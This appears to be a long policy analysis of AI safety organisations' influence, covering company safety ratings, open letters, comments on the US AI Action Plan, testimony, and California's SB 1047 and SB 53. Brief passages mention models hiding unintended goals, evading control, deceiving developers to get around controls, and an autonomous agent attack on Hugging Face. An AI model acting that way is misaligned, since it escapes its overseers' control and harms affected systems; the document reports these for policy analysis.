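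Some of the criteria are open to challenge. One indicator is whether a company answered the institute's own survey, and another is whether it endorsed a 2025 statement the institute published, so a company can lose marks for disagreeing with the institute. The experts' individual grades are confidential, so readers cannot see whether a C reflects agreement or an average of Bs and Ds. The institute acknowledges the larger limitation that it relies mainly on public information and cannot verify what companies tell it.

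The survey lets companies make their case before the experts grade them. Mistral did not answer it, came last, and then told AFP that the framework did not suit its approach, according to The Straits Times' *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think-tank warns*. Mistral releases models that anyone can download and modify, and its objection is fair for some indicators, since a developer cannot easily stop people from removing the safeguards on a downloaded model. But a company that releases open models can still publish a safety framework or a whistleblowing policy. A rater can address such objections by sending each company its evidence sheet before grading and printing the reply beside the grade.

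### How the grades have moved

In the first edition, in 2024, Anthropic led with a C, Meta failed, and none of the other four companies did better than D+, according to an IEEE Spectrum article reposted as *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*. The table gives the scores from the three editions since then. The summer 2025 scores come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), which listed Z.ai under its earlier name, Zhipu AI.

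| Company | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.64) | C+ | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | C (2.10) | C+ | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | C- (1.76) | C | C (2.01) |
| Meta | D (1.06) | D | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai | F (0.62) | D | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not graded | D- | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | D (1.23) | D | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | F (0.37) | D | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | Not graded | Not graded | F (0.33) |

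The letter grades make some changes look larger than they are. OpenAI dropped from C+ to C in the latest edition, but it missed a C+ by only 0.02 points and scored higher than it had a year earlier. xAI's score, however, nearly halved in a year, perhaps partly because xAI had answered earlier surveys but not this one. The institute also added two indicators to the 2026 edition, on serious incidents and military use, and one new expert joined the panel, so small changes in score may not reflect any change at the companies.

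Anthropic's overall score is the most surprising, because it rose by 0.02 points from summer 2025 even though the experts objected strongly to the leading companies' retreats from their pause commitments, including Anthropic's. An average of 37 indicators can easily hide the change that critics care about most. The press still noticed the weakened commitments, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) led with them instead of the ranking. A prominent written finding may be more useful to a rater than the grade.

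### Scoring a policy line by line

The SaferAI study is narrower than the index but much more detailed. Stelling and colleagues assessed the written safety policies of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They published a score for each company on each criterion, along with supporting quotations, their reasoning and suggested improvements. This lets a company that disputes its mark identify the exact judgement it thinks is wrong.

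Scores ranged from 34 percent for Anthropic to 8 percent for Cohere, with a median of 18 percent. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept. The median score for having an executive dedicated to managing risk was zero.

These marks are low partly because the comparison with much older industries is demanding. The researchers therefore also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it adopted the best practice among the twelve on every criterion. That score is 54 percent, three times the median.

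| Dimension | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

The overall ceiling matches a simple average of the four dimensions: (75 + 54 + 47 + 39) / 4 = 53.75. Weighting governance at 40 percent and the others at 20 percent each would raise the ceiling to about 58 percent. Giving the 40 percent weight to analysis and evaluation instead would lower it to about 51 percent.

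Weights can matter far more within a single criterion, where a policy may do one thing well and omit another. Suppose a hypothetical criterion has two parts, and a company scores 90 percent on the first and zero on the second. If the first part carries 85 percent of the weight, the company gets 0.85 × 90 = 76.5 percent. If the two parts are weighted equally, the same policy gets 45 percent.

| Weight of the part scored 90% | Weight of the part scored zero | Result |
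|---|---|---|
| 85% | 15% | 76.5% |
| 70% | 30% | 63% |
| 50% | 50% | 45% |
| 15% | 85% | 13.5% |

A rater should therefore fix its weights before it sees the scores, publish them, and check whether the ranking survives other reasonable choices.

Different raters can also give very different impressions of the same company. In July 2025, Semafor's *AI firms unprepared for existential risk, major reports argue* (2025) reported that Anthropic had ranked first with both the Future of Life Institute, which gave it a C+, and SaferAI, which gave it 35 out of 100. The first score sounds mediocre and the second sounds like a clear failure, but the institute was grading safety practices in general, while SaferAI was grading policies. The two organisations' ratings are not fully independent, because the institute's 2026 index used SaferAI's indicators and evidence for its safety frameworks domain,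 although the institute's own experts did the grading.

A high score for a policy also does not show that the company follows it. Stelling and colleagues list this as a limitation of their study, along with having assessed only whether commitments were present, not how good they were.

### Did companies change after being graded?

The survey has drawn the clearest response from companies. The Future of Life Institute's *Policy and Research* page records that five leading companies took part for the first time in December 2025, which gave the public new information. Five of nine companies answered the next survey, but xAI had stopped taking part. Answering earns credit in the index, so a company might respond only to improve its grade. That would still be influence over disclosure, but not over how the company trains or tests its models.

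The grades are harder to link to new safety policies. Meta rose from an F in 2024 to a D+ in 2026 and published a more detailed framework over that period. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI also published or updated theirs. But the institute itself connects these updates to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and the European Union, so the companies would probably have made many of them without the index.

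SaferAI's 780 sets of suggestions could provide strong evidence of influence if a company adopted a distinctive suggestion soon after publication, when no law required it and no rival had done it. However, Stelling and colleagues found revisions that made commitments weaker or vaguer without a clear justification, and the four highest-ranked companies in the 2026 index had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause.

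So far, the ratings have provided more information about companies than demonstrable improvements in their conduct. They may have more effect through people outside the companies. A legislator can use SaferAI's findings to see which duties the voluntary policies leave out, and a job applicant can ask an employer about its failing grade. Neither organisation has shown how often people use the ratings in these ways.

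### Letters that ask for much and for little

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter urging all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and to develop shared safety protocols in the meantime. *List of Signatories in the Letter* (2023) includes Elon Musk. No major developer paused, and Musk started xAI the same year. The institute does credit the letter with starting a global debate.

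Two months later the Center for AI Safety took the opposite approach with its *Statement on AI Risk*, which calls reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The center wanted to make it widely known how many experts took the risk seriously. The statement proposed no law, deadline or change in anyone's behaviour, so Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei could sign it without committing their companies to anything.

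In autumn 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a third statement, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. The institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) records signatures from six current staff at Anthropic, five at Google DeepMind and four at OpenAI, but none from those companies' leaders. Z.ai's Peng Zhang was the only chief executive to sign. Z.ai still received an F for existential safety the following summer, and the experts criticised it for having no published safety framework. Even a chief executive's signature on a demanding statement is therefore weak evidence of what the company will do.

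### "Not a safe AI company"

On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signatories wrote that Anthropic warns about AI that improves itself "yet races to build it first", uses its safety reputation to attract investors and staff, and has quietly weakened its pledges while lobbying for rules that suit it. They concluded that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026) noted that the complaint, which concerned the company's conduct, did not rest on a technical test of its models.

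The first signatories included the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, and the Turing Award winner Judea Pearl. They also included people who want AI development to stop, such as Holly Elmore of PauseAI US, and people who want it to go faster, such as Guillaume Verdon, who founded the movement for accelerating AI under the name Beff Jezos. *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart* (Frank, 2026) reported about 430 signatures by the next evening, and the center counted more than 1,000 by November 24.

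The coalition appears to be the Center for AI Safety's own campaign, with many supporters. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, reported that the center organised it, and the statement's website gives the center's email addresses for press and general enquiries. In *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), however, the center announced that it had "joined" the coalition.

Public evidence supports much of the complaint. According to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company*, Anthropic's investor filing described a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps build the next and may give the company a competitive advantage. Anthropic did weaken its pledges, but "quietly" is unfair, because it published the new policy and Karnofsky defended it at length in public. The center also alleges that Anthropic tried to weaken safety bills in California and New York.

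Anthropic did not immediately respond to a request for comment from The National for *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026), but it had answered similar criticism earlier in the autumn. In September, after a researcher resigned and accused it of "gambling with our lives", a spokesperson said it had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. In October Amodei replied in detail to Nathan Calvin, a policy advocate who had listed ways Anthropic's conduct fell short of its warnings. Amodei pointed to decisions that had lost the company money or goodwill, such as delaying its Mythos model, filtering biological questions aggressively and refusing to sell to companies based in China. thezvi accepted that these losses were substantial, but thought a company could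 be the best available and still not be good enough.

That distinction also reconciles the statement with the AI Safety Index, which ranks Anthropic first but gives it only a C+. It is less clear whether attacking the highest-ranked company makes the others safer. Rivals might conclude that a reputation for safety attracts more criticism than it is worth, but if Anthropic could keep its reputation whatever it did, it would have less reason to keep its promises. The signatories' case would have been stronger if they had named changes that would satisfy them, such as restoring the pause commitment. Because they made no specific demand, Anthropic has nothing to accept and outsiders cannot tell whether the campaign worked. The campaign did not stop the share sale, which raised $81.3 billion.

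### Which message moves the public?

A mass campaign needs ordinary people to act, though famous signatories may impress officials and journalists. In March 2026 the Social Change Lab, which studies protest and social movements, ran a randomised trial with 3,467 British adults. It measured how willing participants were to act on different harms from AI after reading about them. The team registered its plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards.

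| Harm | Score for willingness to act |
|---|---|
| Environmental damage | 100 |
| Job losses | 58 |
| Damage to relationships | 38 |
| Human extinction | 14 |

Extinction, the danger that motivates much of the AI safety field, came last. By the end, more than a quarter of all participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation, so some of the willingness turned into action, but this figure does not show which message produced the signatures.

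The top score of exactly 100 suggests that the researchers scaled the other scores against the most effective message. If so, a score of 14 does not mean that 14 percent of people would act, and the scores alone do not show how many more people the environmental message persuaded. The trial also measured responses shortly after people had read a text, whereas a campaign has to keep supporters for years.

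A safety organisation should not switch to a message just because it scores highest. People angry about a data centre's water use might win a limit on it, but that would not stop a model from helping someone make a weapon. The best message also depends on the audience. ControlAI, for example, collected its parliamentary signatures while warning about superintelligence. An organisation can also mention extinction without making people less concerned about other harms. In experiments with about 10,800 people in Britain and the United States, Hoes and Gilardi found that stories about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms.

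The trial gives campaigners a good reason to test their messages before spending heavily on them. The most useful test would compare messages about demands that would reduce catastrophic risk, such as compulsory outside testing, and measure whether people contact their representatives.

### Working with companies or opposing them

Organisations that work with developers can learn things that campaigners cannot, but a developer may refuse access to a group that publicly calls it reckless. The leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, ControlAI and The Midas Project all signed the statement, but nobody listed on its website gives METR, Apollo Research, Redwood Research or Transluce as an affiliation.

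Critics of cooperation worry that access to companies affects an organisation's judgement. An evaluator can tell a company to improve its monitoring but will find it much harder to say the company should not be building the model at all. METR and Redwood admitted that fear of discouraging future invitations affected their Hugging Face report, which supports this worry. Campaigners have less to lose by being blunt, but they also have less evidence, and a company can more easily dismiss them as uninformed.

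Campaigners can cite METR's findings, and public pressure can give a developer a reason to invite METR to evaluate its models. But confrontation can also hurt evaluators if companies come to see every outsider as a future opponent.

An organisation can campaign against a developer and still do cooperative work if that work does not depend on the developer's goodwill. The Center for AI Safety can attack Anthropic in public and still publish benchmarks, because anyone with access to a released model can run them. An evaluator embedded in a developer would risk losing its access if it campaigned against that developer, and readers might doubt its findings even if it kept its access.

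The Future of Life Institute is in a more awkward position. When the first index came out in 2024, its president, Max Tegmark, said the purpose was "not to shame anybody". Two years later he signed the statement against Anthropic and warned investors that they were risking "the lives of their loved ones". The institute's chief executive, Anthony Aguirre, and its head of government affairs also signed, as did David Krueger, one of the seven experts who had graded Anthropic that summer. The grades came before the statement and put Anthropic at the top, so there is no sign that hostility lowered them. But Anthropic could reasonably object to Krueger grading it again.

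The institute could reduce the problem by asking experts not to grade companies they have campaigned against, and by publishing each expert's marks. It could also hand the index to a separate body that takes no part in campaigns. It has a practical reason to do so, because the index relies on voluntary survey answers from companies, and Anthropic could stop answering, as xAI did.

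## Advising governments through submissions, testimony and staff

Organisations that want governments to act on AI can advise officials directly, with or without campaigning in public. The easiest way is to send a policy submission, which any group can do without an invitation. Testimony, contracts and government jobs bring an adviser closer to the decision, but they require an invitation or offer.

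### From an official request to a finished plan

A US agency normally has to publish a proposal, invite comments and consider them before it issues a binding rule. A request for information is a looser process in which the agency names a subject, sets a deadline and collects ideas, with no duty to answer them.

The Trump administration used a request for information to prepare its AI Action Plan. On January 23, 2025, the president ordered officials to write the plan within 180 days. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) opened the request on February 6 and closed it on March 15. According to NITRD, the federal research office that helped run the request, the plan was meant to sustain America's AI dominance and avoid unnecessarily burdensome requirements for companies. The government published 10,068 responses in late April, and the White House (2025) released the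 plan on July 23.

Dean Ball, the OSTP adviser who wrote most of the plan, described the process in Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan*. Ball found many of the responses helpful and a few "extremely useful", especially those that made specific, practical points on subjects such as power for data centres. But Ball had done most of the research behind the plan before joining the White House, and by late April the draft was about 75 percent similar to the published version. Winning over the agencies took the next two and a half months, and each agency saw only the parts that concerned it until the very end.

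A group that submitted on the last day therefore had about six weeks to affect most of the text. After that, its best chance was probably to persuade an agency reviewing a section. The Department of Commerce would have been a good choice, because the plan mentioned it so often that it received nearly the whole draft.

### What makes a submission usable

The plan contains more than 90 recommendations. Ball wanted federal agencies to be able to carry out each one with their existing legal powers and budgets, and many begin with the name of the office in charge. A submission written in the same way saves officials work. It needs to name an office, propose a specific action, give evidence that the office can check and, ideally, include wording that an official can paste into a draft.

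An official can quickly accept, reject or amend a recommendation that names a specific action, such as this invented example: "The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) should lead work to publish a method for measuring how much of a developer's AI research is done by its own models." A recommendation that "the government should take loss of control seriously" gives the official no specific action to consider.

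Evidence seems to matter to the people who read comments. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva et al., 2026) cites a survey of 115 former US Environmental Protection Agency officials, who valued comments containing data and technical recommendations.

Safety groups also had to decide how far to adopt the administration's language. A forum post, *Request for Information for a New US AI Action Plan (OSTP RFI)* (2025), suggested presenting safety as a way to maintain American leadership. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, took a similar approach in its *Response to OSTP RFI on AI Action Plan* (2025), which offered ways to "build trust in American AI, deny advantages to adversaries, and prepare to adapt". This framing is reasonable if the organisation believes the reasons it gives. But a group that defends safety testing only as a way to beat China will have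 few arguments left if officials decide that testing slows America down.

### METR's submission, point by point

METR's *Response to Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is dated March 15, the day of the deadline. The 15-page submission opens with three concerns: that AI agents were getting better at long tasks, that AI was starting to speed up AI research, and that models might hide unintended goals. To support the first, METR previewed its own unpublished time-horizon research, which found that the length of tasks agents could complete had grown more than 100-fold in five years.

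METR then recommended four priority actions. The last included its most usable request, which concerned the Census Bureau's regular survey of tens of thousands of firms about their use of AI. The Bureau had asked permission to add more questions, and METR suggested directing the Office of Management and Budget to approve them. An official reading this would know which office had to act, what it had to do and that the paperwork already existed.

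METR's request for compulsory reporting of large training runs was much less usable. METR did not say which office should receive the reports, and it suggested building on an export rule from the last week of the Biden administration. It also made the request to officials who had asked for help removing burdens.

The policy database AGORA reproduces the plan's text in *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), so anyone can search it to check what became of METR's points. CAISI, in the table, is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a part of NIST that was still called the US AI Safety Institute when METR wrote.

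| METR's priority action | Closest items in the plan | What the plan left out |
|---|---|---|
| Help developers improve security and internal controls | Work with developers against hackers and insider threats; set standards for high-security government data centres | Graded security standards for private developers |
| Set standards for how and when developers test for dangerous abilities | CAISI to evaluate frontier models for weapons and cyber risks, with expert agencies | Rules on when developers should test; tests for autonomy, automated AI research and evading control |
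| Prepare for compulsory reporting, outside oversight and security rules | Research on interpretability and AI control, similar to some that METR proposed | The reporting, oversight and security rules |
| Measure how far AI is automating research | Study AI's effects on jobs, using data such as the same Census survey | Any measure of automated research |

Three of the four actions have a partial match, and the fourth, on compulsory rules, has only a related research programme. Other organisations also asked for most of the matching items, including government testing of models, better security and interpretability research. A bipartisan group in the House of Representatives had already recommended advancing AI evaluations, in a report that the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee (2026) described as largely in line with the plan. With so many possible sources, matching text is weak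 evidence that METR had any influence.

The plan omits the ideas most characteristic of METR, such as tracking automated AI research and testing whether models can evade control. The Census survey is the most distinctive detail in both documents, but the plan cites it as an example of data the government already collects and does not mention the extra questions. METR may have strengthened requests that many others made, but no public evidence shows that it changed the plan. The lack of credit to METR does not show whether it had any influence, because its submission allowed the government to reuse the contents without attribution.

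The plan emphasised deregulation, but it also included measures that safety groups supported. LawAI, a non-profit that studies law and AI, welcomed its sections on interpretability, evaluations and CAISI's work on standards.

### What think tanks and developers asked for

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, used AI to turn the responses into a searchable database. Its *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025) counted 9,313 responses from individuals, about 93 percent of the total. Most of these were very short and hostile to AI, and around 95 percent concerned copyright. IFP identified 721 responses from organisations as the most likely to contain substantive ideas, and extracted 4,784 recommendations from the responses.

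A safety group was therefore competing for attention with several hundred organisations rather than all 10,000 correspondents. Competition was greater for the attention of particular offices. About 12 percent of recommendations were directed at the Department of Commerce, and NIST was the office named most often within any department.

Think tanks tended to focus on security and export controls. Frontier developers focused on infrastructure, deregulation and America's engagement abroad, and avoided ethics, civil rights and evidence of risks. Across all respondents, IFP found 1,129 recommendations about infrastructure and 605 about gathering evidence of risks. Some of the 605 were for standard risk tests and outside auditors, which developers had little reason to request for themselves.

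Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) reached a similar view of the industry by another method in *The People Have Spoken*, a Harvard working paper. They read 45 responses closely and had Google's Gemini model sort the whole set into six "worldviews", such as accelerationist or safety advocate. Technology companies mostly wanted light regulation, and several wanted federal law to override state AI laws. Anthropic was an exception on safety, arguing that developers should have to test their models for national security risks if there was evidence of such risks. Civil society groups put more emphasis on accountability, civil liberties and preventing harm.

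The paper's "civil society" category is too broad to show what non-profits wanted. It puts civil rights groups together with private individuals, trade associations, JPMorgan Chase and PepsiCo. The worldview labels are also uncertain. Gemini agreed with an OpenAI model on about 85 percent of them, but both models could have made the same mistakes.

Batzdorfer and Santagiustina (2026) demonstrated the problem in *Reproducibility is not construct validity*, using 348 submissions to a European consultation on AI regulation. Their model scored how much concern each text expressed about safety, rights and the need for explanations, and gave almost identical scores on five runs. But the scores correlated only weakly (0.03 to 0.18) with the same respondents' survey answers. Business associations sounded more worried in their texts than in the survey. IFP's database is less prone to this problem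 because it mainly records explicit requests, but anyone using it to claim that a group believes something should read the original submission.

*AI in every home*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, compared the responses of 755 organisations with the final plan. The plan generally reflected requests for AI education, data centres, energy and public-private partnerships. It left out privacy law and guardrails for high-risk uses, although many organisations had asked for them, so METR was not alone in failing to win binding rules. It also left out copyright, the subject of nearly all the thousands of letters from individuals. A request's fit with the administration's aims evidently mattered more than the number of people making it.

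### What evidence comments bring, and whether officials use it

Critics of AI policymaking worry that companies will overwhelm regulators with technical information that only they can produce. Tran and colleagues tested part of this claim in November 2026. They collected 2,664 comments on 40 AI-related proposals and requests from 10 federal agencies, excluding very short comments and copies from mass campaigns. They used AI models to extract the sources each comment cited and checked samples by hand.

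For comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters. Universities, government bodies and civil society groups cited significantly more research and legal sources. All types of commenter cited their own work, but a few organisations accounted for more than half of these self-citations. METR also cited itself in its submission on the Action Plan, though only five of the 25 footnotes link to its own pages. An evaluator with original data can hardly avoid citing itself, but officials will trust its argument more readily if it also cites independent work.

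The study is encouraging for research non-profits, which can offer something that companies often leave out. However, it measures what evidence reaches officials, not what they use. Tran and colleagues also describe earlier research by Love on 854 federal rules, which found that agencies made no related change to the binding text in about two-thirds of the cases where they cited a public comment. Love argues that agencies often cite comments to protect a rule in court, so even a named reference in an official document does not by itself show that the evidence changed the decision.

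Aaronson and Moreno (2025), in *Lost in Translation*, were more critical of consultations. They compared an American consultation on AI models whose weights anyone can download, an Australian one on responsible AI and a Colombian one on a national AI roadmap. For each, they recorded how the government sought comments, what background material it provided, who replied and whether officials showed that they had used the replies. Australia received 510 submissions, the United States 326 and Colombia 73. None of the governments advertised widely, and Aaronson and Moreno concluded that officials were not really listening.

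The criticism that responses came from a narrow range of people is well supported. In Colombia, academics sent more than half of the replies. The criticism that under 1 percent of each population took part is less useful, since 1 percent of Australians would be more than a quarter of a million people. Officials may also use a comment without saying so, as the Action Plan's terms allowed. For a safety organisation, low participation is partly an opportunity. Only 17 of the American responses and three of the Colombian ones came from non-profits or other civil society groups, so a well-prepared submission would have had little competition from similar organisations.

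### Testimony and private briefings

METR's list of updates includes five responses to American requests for comment between June 2023 and March 2025, and none since. By autumn 2026 legislators were asking to hear from it. On September 30 its president, Chris Painter, gave written testimony to the US Senate about the Hugging Face attack, similar risks across the industry and how to anticipate future incidents.

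Committees choose their witnesses, so testimony reaches people who have already decided to pay attention. It also puts an organisation's evidence on the public record, where staff can later use it to draft questions or bills. Painter's testimony was well timed. Senator Josh Hawley had sent OpenAI 16 questions about the attack, with answers due the day after Painter testified, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (2026). IAPP saw little chance of an AI safety law before the November election, so the testimony was more likely to inform the Senate's inquiries than to produce a quick vote.

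Companies and their associations testify too. In June 2026 Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit supported by AI developers, testified before a House subcommittee on cybersecurity (Meserole 2026, *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole*). Both Meserole and Painter could speak with technical authority, but only Painter's organisation refuses money from developers.

Legislators may ask franker questions in private. The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (2026) reported plans for an hour-long bipartisan session on September 16 with Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark and METR's Ajeya Cotra. A private briefing leaves no transcript, so outsiders cannot check what the speakers claimed or trace the briefing's effects. Senators may also mistake an evaluator for a campaigner. Tegmark wants a ban on superintelligence, and a senator who hears Cotra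 beside him may assume that METR does too. An evaluator in that position should say at the start which policies, if any, it supports.

### Contracts and the European code of practice

Under a technical assistance contract, a government chooses the question and pays for the answer. The adviser can therefore expect somebody to read the work, whereas a submission may go unread. METR advises the European AI Office on loss-of-control risks under such a contract. In 2025 the European Commission invited bids for about €9 million of technical assistance on AI safety, with separate lots for subjects such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

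Advice to the AI Office can have more force than advice to most AI safety institutes, because the office enforces the EU's AI Act. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) reports that the first institutes, in Britain, the United States and Japan, had no regulatory powers. The office's enforcement role also creates a conflict of interest for METR, which helps the office decide how to assess models while relying on the developers of those models for access. METR should disclose each relationship to the other party, and the AI Office should seek a second opinion from someone who does not need the developers' cooperation.

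Outsiders had an even more direct role in writing the EU's code of practice. The AI Office began the process in autumn 2024 with nearly 1,000 participants in four working groups. Thirteen independent experts chaired the groups and wrote the drafts. They included Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI and Daniel Privitera of the KIRA Center, a German AI non-profit. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on technical ways to reduce risk.

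Participants could comment on each draft, but the chairs decided what went into the next one. Ball had the same advantage in Washington, where the person who "holds the pen" decided what to do when agencies gave conflicting feedback. The chairs' control had limits, though. They had to stay within the AI Act, and model developers had their own workshops with them, which Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, criticised as privileged access.

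The code is much better suited to process tracing than the Action Plan, because the AI Office published three drafts before the final version of July 2025. An investigator could look for a requirement that first appeared after a particular group proposed it. Until someone does this, the chairs' positions show that safety researchers had a strong opportunity to shape the code, but not which parts would have been different without them.

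### Fellows and researchers inside government

Fellowships pay for people with technical knowledge to work in government for a limited time. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, founded in 2022, trains fellows and helps place them in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy has been a major funder.

In October 2023 Politico reported that fellows with this funding were working in congressional offices and agencies shaping AI policy. Critics told Politico that the network was drawing attention towards speculative catastrophes and away from present harms such as discrimination. They also feared that the licensing rules some members favoured would protect leading developers, to which Open Philanthropy had personal and financial ties. Horizon replied that it did not tell fellows what policies to support.

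Horizon's reply addresses only the charge that funders give instructions. A funder can also affect policy by supporting people who already share its view of the danger. Ball, who was not a Horizon fellow, shows how much an adviser's existing ideas can matter, since most of the research for the Action Plan predated the job. If many of the technically trained people in Congress learned about AI from the same small community, their employers may mistake one side of a dispute for expert consensus.

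Defenders of the fellowships reply that governments do not have enough technical staff, and the evidence supports them. Ball recalled that OSTP had only 25 or 30 people. In 2024 the US AI Safety Institute had around a dozen staff and $10 million, according to Araujo and colleagues. The Action Plan itself made recruiting leading AI researchers a priority for agencies. An office without its own expert will still get technical advice, but much of it will come from companies. Ending one foundation's fellowships would also not remove private money from Congress. In December 2023 Politico reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and others were helping to fund a different group of AI fellows in the Senate.

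Researchers have also moved into permanent government posts. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute in 2024. VentureBeat reported that some NIST staff had opposed the appointment because of Christiano's links to effective altruism. In Britain, Jade Leung, who helped start the Centre for the Governance of AI and then worked at OpenAI, became chief technology officer of the UK's AI Safety Institute. The British institute had £100 million to spend and had recruited dozens of researchers by 2024.

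Araujo and colleagues report concerns about the institutes similar to the complaint about fellows. Some analysts thought that specialising in safety might lead the institutes to neglect fairness or innovation, and that closeness to industry might affect their impartiality. But staff do not control an institute's direction. The Trump administration, for example, renamed the American institute and gave it new tasks, such as checking Chinese models for Communist Party talking points.

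The shortage of expertise is a good reason to keep the fellowships, but not to rely on one foundation as a main funder. Governments could pay more of the salaries, as Britain does at its institute. Until they do, a fellowship programme can publish who pays for each placement, recruit people who disagree about which AI risks matter most, and keep fellows from working on bills that their funders are lobbying for.

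## Drafting laws and campaigning for them

Some AI safety organisations do more than advise officials, who can ignore advice. They also help write bills, find legislators to introduce them and campaign for their passage, because a law binds developers whether or not they agree with it. The organisations usually have to give up much of the original text in the process.

### What it means to sponsor a bill

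In California, a bill's author is the legislator who introduces it, and its sponsor is usually an outside group that developed the proposal and works to get it passed. The sponsor typically supplies draft wording, recruits supporters and witnesses, and helps negotiate amendments, but the author can accept changes the sponsor dislikes. In Congress, the sponsor is the member who introduces the bill, so the two meanings are easy to confuse. For example, CIO Dive called state senator Jerry McNerney the sponsor of SB 813, a 2026 California bill. McNerney was its author, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* lists Fathom as the sponsor.

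Lobbying on someone else's bill takes much less work than sponsoring one. A sponsor may spend a year or more on a bill, and its reputation suffers if the compromises go too far. Other groups can send a letter of support or ask for one amendment, even late in the process. Redwood Research, for example, registered its support for California's SB 53 but did not sponsor it. The legislature's list of that bill's supporters has more than 50 entries, including three versions of Encode's name, so the number of entries is a poor measure of how much any group did. For a charity, sponsoring a bill and supporting someone else's both count as lobbying.

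### SB 1047 and the veto

SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024, had three sponsors: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode (then called Encode Justice) and Economic Security California Action, a group that campaigns on economic policy. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 computing operations. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill that followed, describes what SB 1047 would have required:

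- Before training a model, developers would have needed safety protocols, protection against theft and the ability to shut the model down completely.
- They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.
- They would have had to hire outside auditors to check their compliance.
- A new state board would have issued guidance, set auditing standards and updated which models the law covered.

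A developer whose model caused serious harm, or posed an imminent risk to public safety, could have owed a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train it, and up to 30 percent for a repeat offence. If that computing cost $100 million, the maximum penalties would have been $10 million and $30 million.

The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it applied regardless of whether a model was used for high-risk purposes. But he gave the bill's supporters a reason to try again by agreeing with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and by asking for rules based on evidence.

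Newsom then set up an expert group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley. Its report of June 17, 2025 recommended openness about safety practices, incident reporting and independent evaluation.

### What SB 53 gave up

Encode and Economic Security California Action also sponsored Wiener's next bill, SB 53, along with the Secure AI Project, a policy non-profit. The bill at first dealt mainly with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. On July 9, Wiener announced amendments that added duties for developers. Encode AI (2025) said the amendments would put into law both the expert group's recommendations and promises that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already made.

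The bill briefly became stricter. An earlier edition of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), from mid-July, shows that the committee added a requirement for annual outside audits, starting in 2030 so that the new auditing industry had time to grow. Amendments on September 5 removed the audits and much else to answer opponents' objections.

| Provision | Summer 2025 | Final version |
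|---|---|---|
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million per violation |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees and contractors | Employees who work on critical safety risks |
| Developers with the fullest duties | More than $100 million in annual revenue | More than $500 million |
| Risk assessments of models used internally | Published | Confidential summaries for the state |
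| Loss of control that counts as an incident | Causes death, injury or property damage | Causes death or injury |
| Who updates the definition of a large developer | The Attorney General, by regulation | The legislature, with official advice |

The final version also stopped cities and counties from regulating frontier models themselves. However, it broadened the definition of a "catastrophic" risk by lowering the threshold from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50. The alternative threshold of $1 billion in damage stayed the same.

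The loss of contractor protection affects safety organisations because, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted, it leaves outside testers and auditors without the bill's whistleblower protections. An evaluator that finds a developer has misled the public has to rely on its own contract and other laws for protection.

The narrower definition of an incident could matter as much. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 injured nobody, so the attack would not count as a loss of control under SB 53. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it.

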